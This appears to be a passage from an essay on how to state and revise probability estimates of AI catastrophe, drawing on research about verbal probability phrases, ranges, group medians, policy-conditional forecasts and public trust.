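In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Many common phrases are just as unreliable. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%. One health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors thought "high risk" meant 40–50% and "low risk" meant 5–10%. An expert who calls a 6% chance of AI catastrophe a high risk may therefore lead people to imagine a chance seven times as large. Calling it a low risk may give them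 roughly the right number but also the impression that the risk is acceptable.

The words used to express a probability can also imply advice. Teigen describes an experiment about a woman considering a new migraine treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all of them recommended it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did, although people took both phrases to mean about 30–35%. When they were given a number instead, 58% recommended it. "There is some possibility that AI will kill us" and "it is quite uncertain that AI will kill us" could similarly lead people to support opposite policies.

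Putting a number next to a probability phrase helps people interpret it more consistently, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. This matters particularly for unlikely events, because people who see only words tend to overestimate low probabilities, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. For chances below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests giving expected frequencies, such as 4 in 1,000. It warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some people take the larger number to mean a greater risk.

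Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures. Adding a numerical range to an estimate barely reduced trust in it, and the small drop could have been chance. A sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust about five times as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, in which a range slightly lowered trust in COVID-19 statistics but not in their source. Both experiments were about measurable facts, and people may react differently to a range for something nobody can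 measure.

A range also needs an explanation. Teigen reports that people often treat every value in a range as equally likely. If the person in the worked example said only "between 1% and 15%", many people would assume the midpoint, 8%, which is higher than the actual average. In studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as honest and competent, but 8–20% saw them as the opposite.

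*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomised trials in which a plain sentence about the quality of the evidence improved people's understanding of how sure they could be about a health study, but most participants still got it wrong. Adding a margin of error made them think the evidence was weaker than it was. Part of the audience will probably misunderstand even a carefully stated p(doom).

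### What a group's median can hide

Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and the other 40 put it at 30%. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the 40 had said 2%. A median doesn't reflect how high a minority's estimates are, even when that minority is 40% of the group.

Taking the median of a group's estimates is dangerous if the minority knows something. If nine engineers think a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing this year and the tenth, who has inspected the foundations, says 50%, the median is 0.1%. The average is about 5%, which is better but still leaves out the most important fact, which is what the tenth engineer saw. The town needs to hear it. The tenth engineer may have misread a gauge, so a high outlier isn't automatically right either.

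*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. A median leaves out both, and surveys of the public have the same problem. Rethink Priorities found that the most common answer Americans gave for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was around 15%. A headline could accurately report either figure, but the two would give very different impressions.

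For a natural pandemic that kills a million people within ten years, Samotsvety lists six forecasts (30%, 25%, 24%, 28%, 10% and 21.6%), their range and an aggregate of 22%. Readers can see that five forecasters roughly agree and one gave a much lower number, and they can ask why. A panel too large to print every number in a headline can still report what share of its members gave more than 10% and summarise their reasons.

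### Asking about policies instead

Some people who are very worried about AI still think p(doom) is a dumb meme. They complain that it is vague and that people copy one another's numbers. Their most interesting objection is that it treats the future as something to watch rather than decide. A doctor can estimate the chance that a patient will give up smoking, but the patient has to choose whether to do it. Humanity is in the patient's position with AI, since people decide whether to build superintelligence and how carefully.

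An overall probability can even suggest the opposite of what a person believes. In this invented example, two people both say 6%.

| | Risk if governments slow AI down | Risk if companies race ahead | Chance of a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about the technology | 6% | 6% | 90% | 6% |
| Optimist about governments | 2% | 42% | 90% | 6% |

The optimist about governments thinks a race would be terrible and puts the risk at 6% only because they trust governments to prevent one. If ministers hear the 6% and conclude that they needn't act, their inaction will allow the race, and the risk will be 42%. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling too, because a leader who announces that rival countries will never slow down also tells those rivals not to expect restraint in return.

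Critics therefore want to ask what the risk would be under particular policies. That question needs careful wording, because governments might slow AI down only after something frightening has happened. Catastrophe could then be more likely given a slowdown than without one, even if slowing down always reduces the risk. The questioner can avoid this problem by asking people to imagine that everything known about AI today stays the same and only the policy differs.

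One reply is that almost nobody can change the overall probability much. The difference between a campaigner's best and worst efforts might change it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the campaigner can forecast the outcome much as they would forecast the weather. This is a fair defence of private estimates, but it doesn't apply to a government, or to a large movement whose members all reason in the same way.

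Another reply is that asking people for their p(doom) starts useful conversations. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking someone who works at a leading AI company. An answer below 1% would lead to a discussion of the basic arguments for the danger, while an answer of 80% would lead to a discussion of what a person in that job should do about it. The post concedes that people mean different things by p(doom) and defer to one another too much, and it doesn't recommend spreading the term.

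These replies justify asking first for the overall probability of catastrophe, then for its probability under particular policies. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs the overall probability, because they have to live with whatever policies governments choose, while the people choosing those policies need the conditional probabilities.

### Revising the number

When new evidence arrives, a person can revise their credence in four steps:

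1. Write down the old number, when they gave it, and exactly which event and deadline it covered.
2. List what they have learned since then, and how likely they thought each item was.
3. Look up the credence they said they would have if they learned these things.
4. If the new credence is different, work out whether the cause is further evidence, a mistake in the old estimate or an overreaction, and say which.

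The first step prevents false comparisons. Someone who said 6% "by 2050" in 2026 and says 6% "within 25 years" in 2030 has moved the deadline to 2055, so their view may have changed even though the number hasn't. The second and third steps help the person in the worked example notice that jumping to 40% is an overreaction. If rapid progress is the only item on their list, they can see that they had planned to go to 15%.

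People often skip the last step because it is embarrassing. When Carlsmith came to think his 5% was too low, he added a note to his report saying so. Robins went further and explained his revision item by item. In 2025 he started from an inside view of 37.5% and multiplied the odds by several factors that made doom less likely, which gave a final credence of 3.38%. Applying the same factors to this year's inside view of 42.22% would have given about 4%. So less than one point of the rise to 17.42% came from new evidence, and the other 13 came from his new method.

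Robins says his old method was wrong. He had taken the calm of AI developers and government officials as a sign that they knew of no serious danger, and he now calls this "incredibly politically naive". He has also dropped an adjustment for humanity's long survival and reduced the weight he gives superforecasters from 80% to 60%. All three changes raise his estimate. Each may be right, but since they all point the same way, he might not have looked as hard for mistakes in a method that gave too high an answer.

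Groups can also revise their forecasts on the record. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists again about AI's likely impact by 2040, about nine months after first asking them. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

An expert who changes a published probability may fear losing the public's trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a government message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than it had claimed. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whose message had mentioned uncertainty. If the same holds for AI, someone who says 6% today and adds that their estimate could reach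 40% by 2030 will find it easier to say 40% if their estimate does rise that far.
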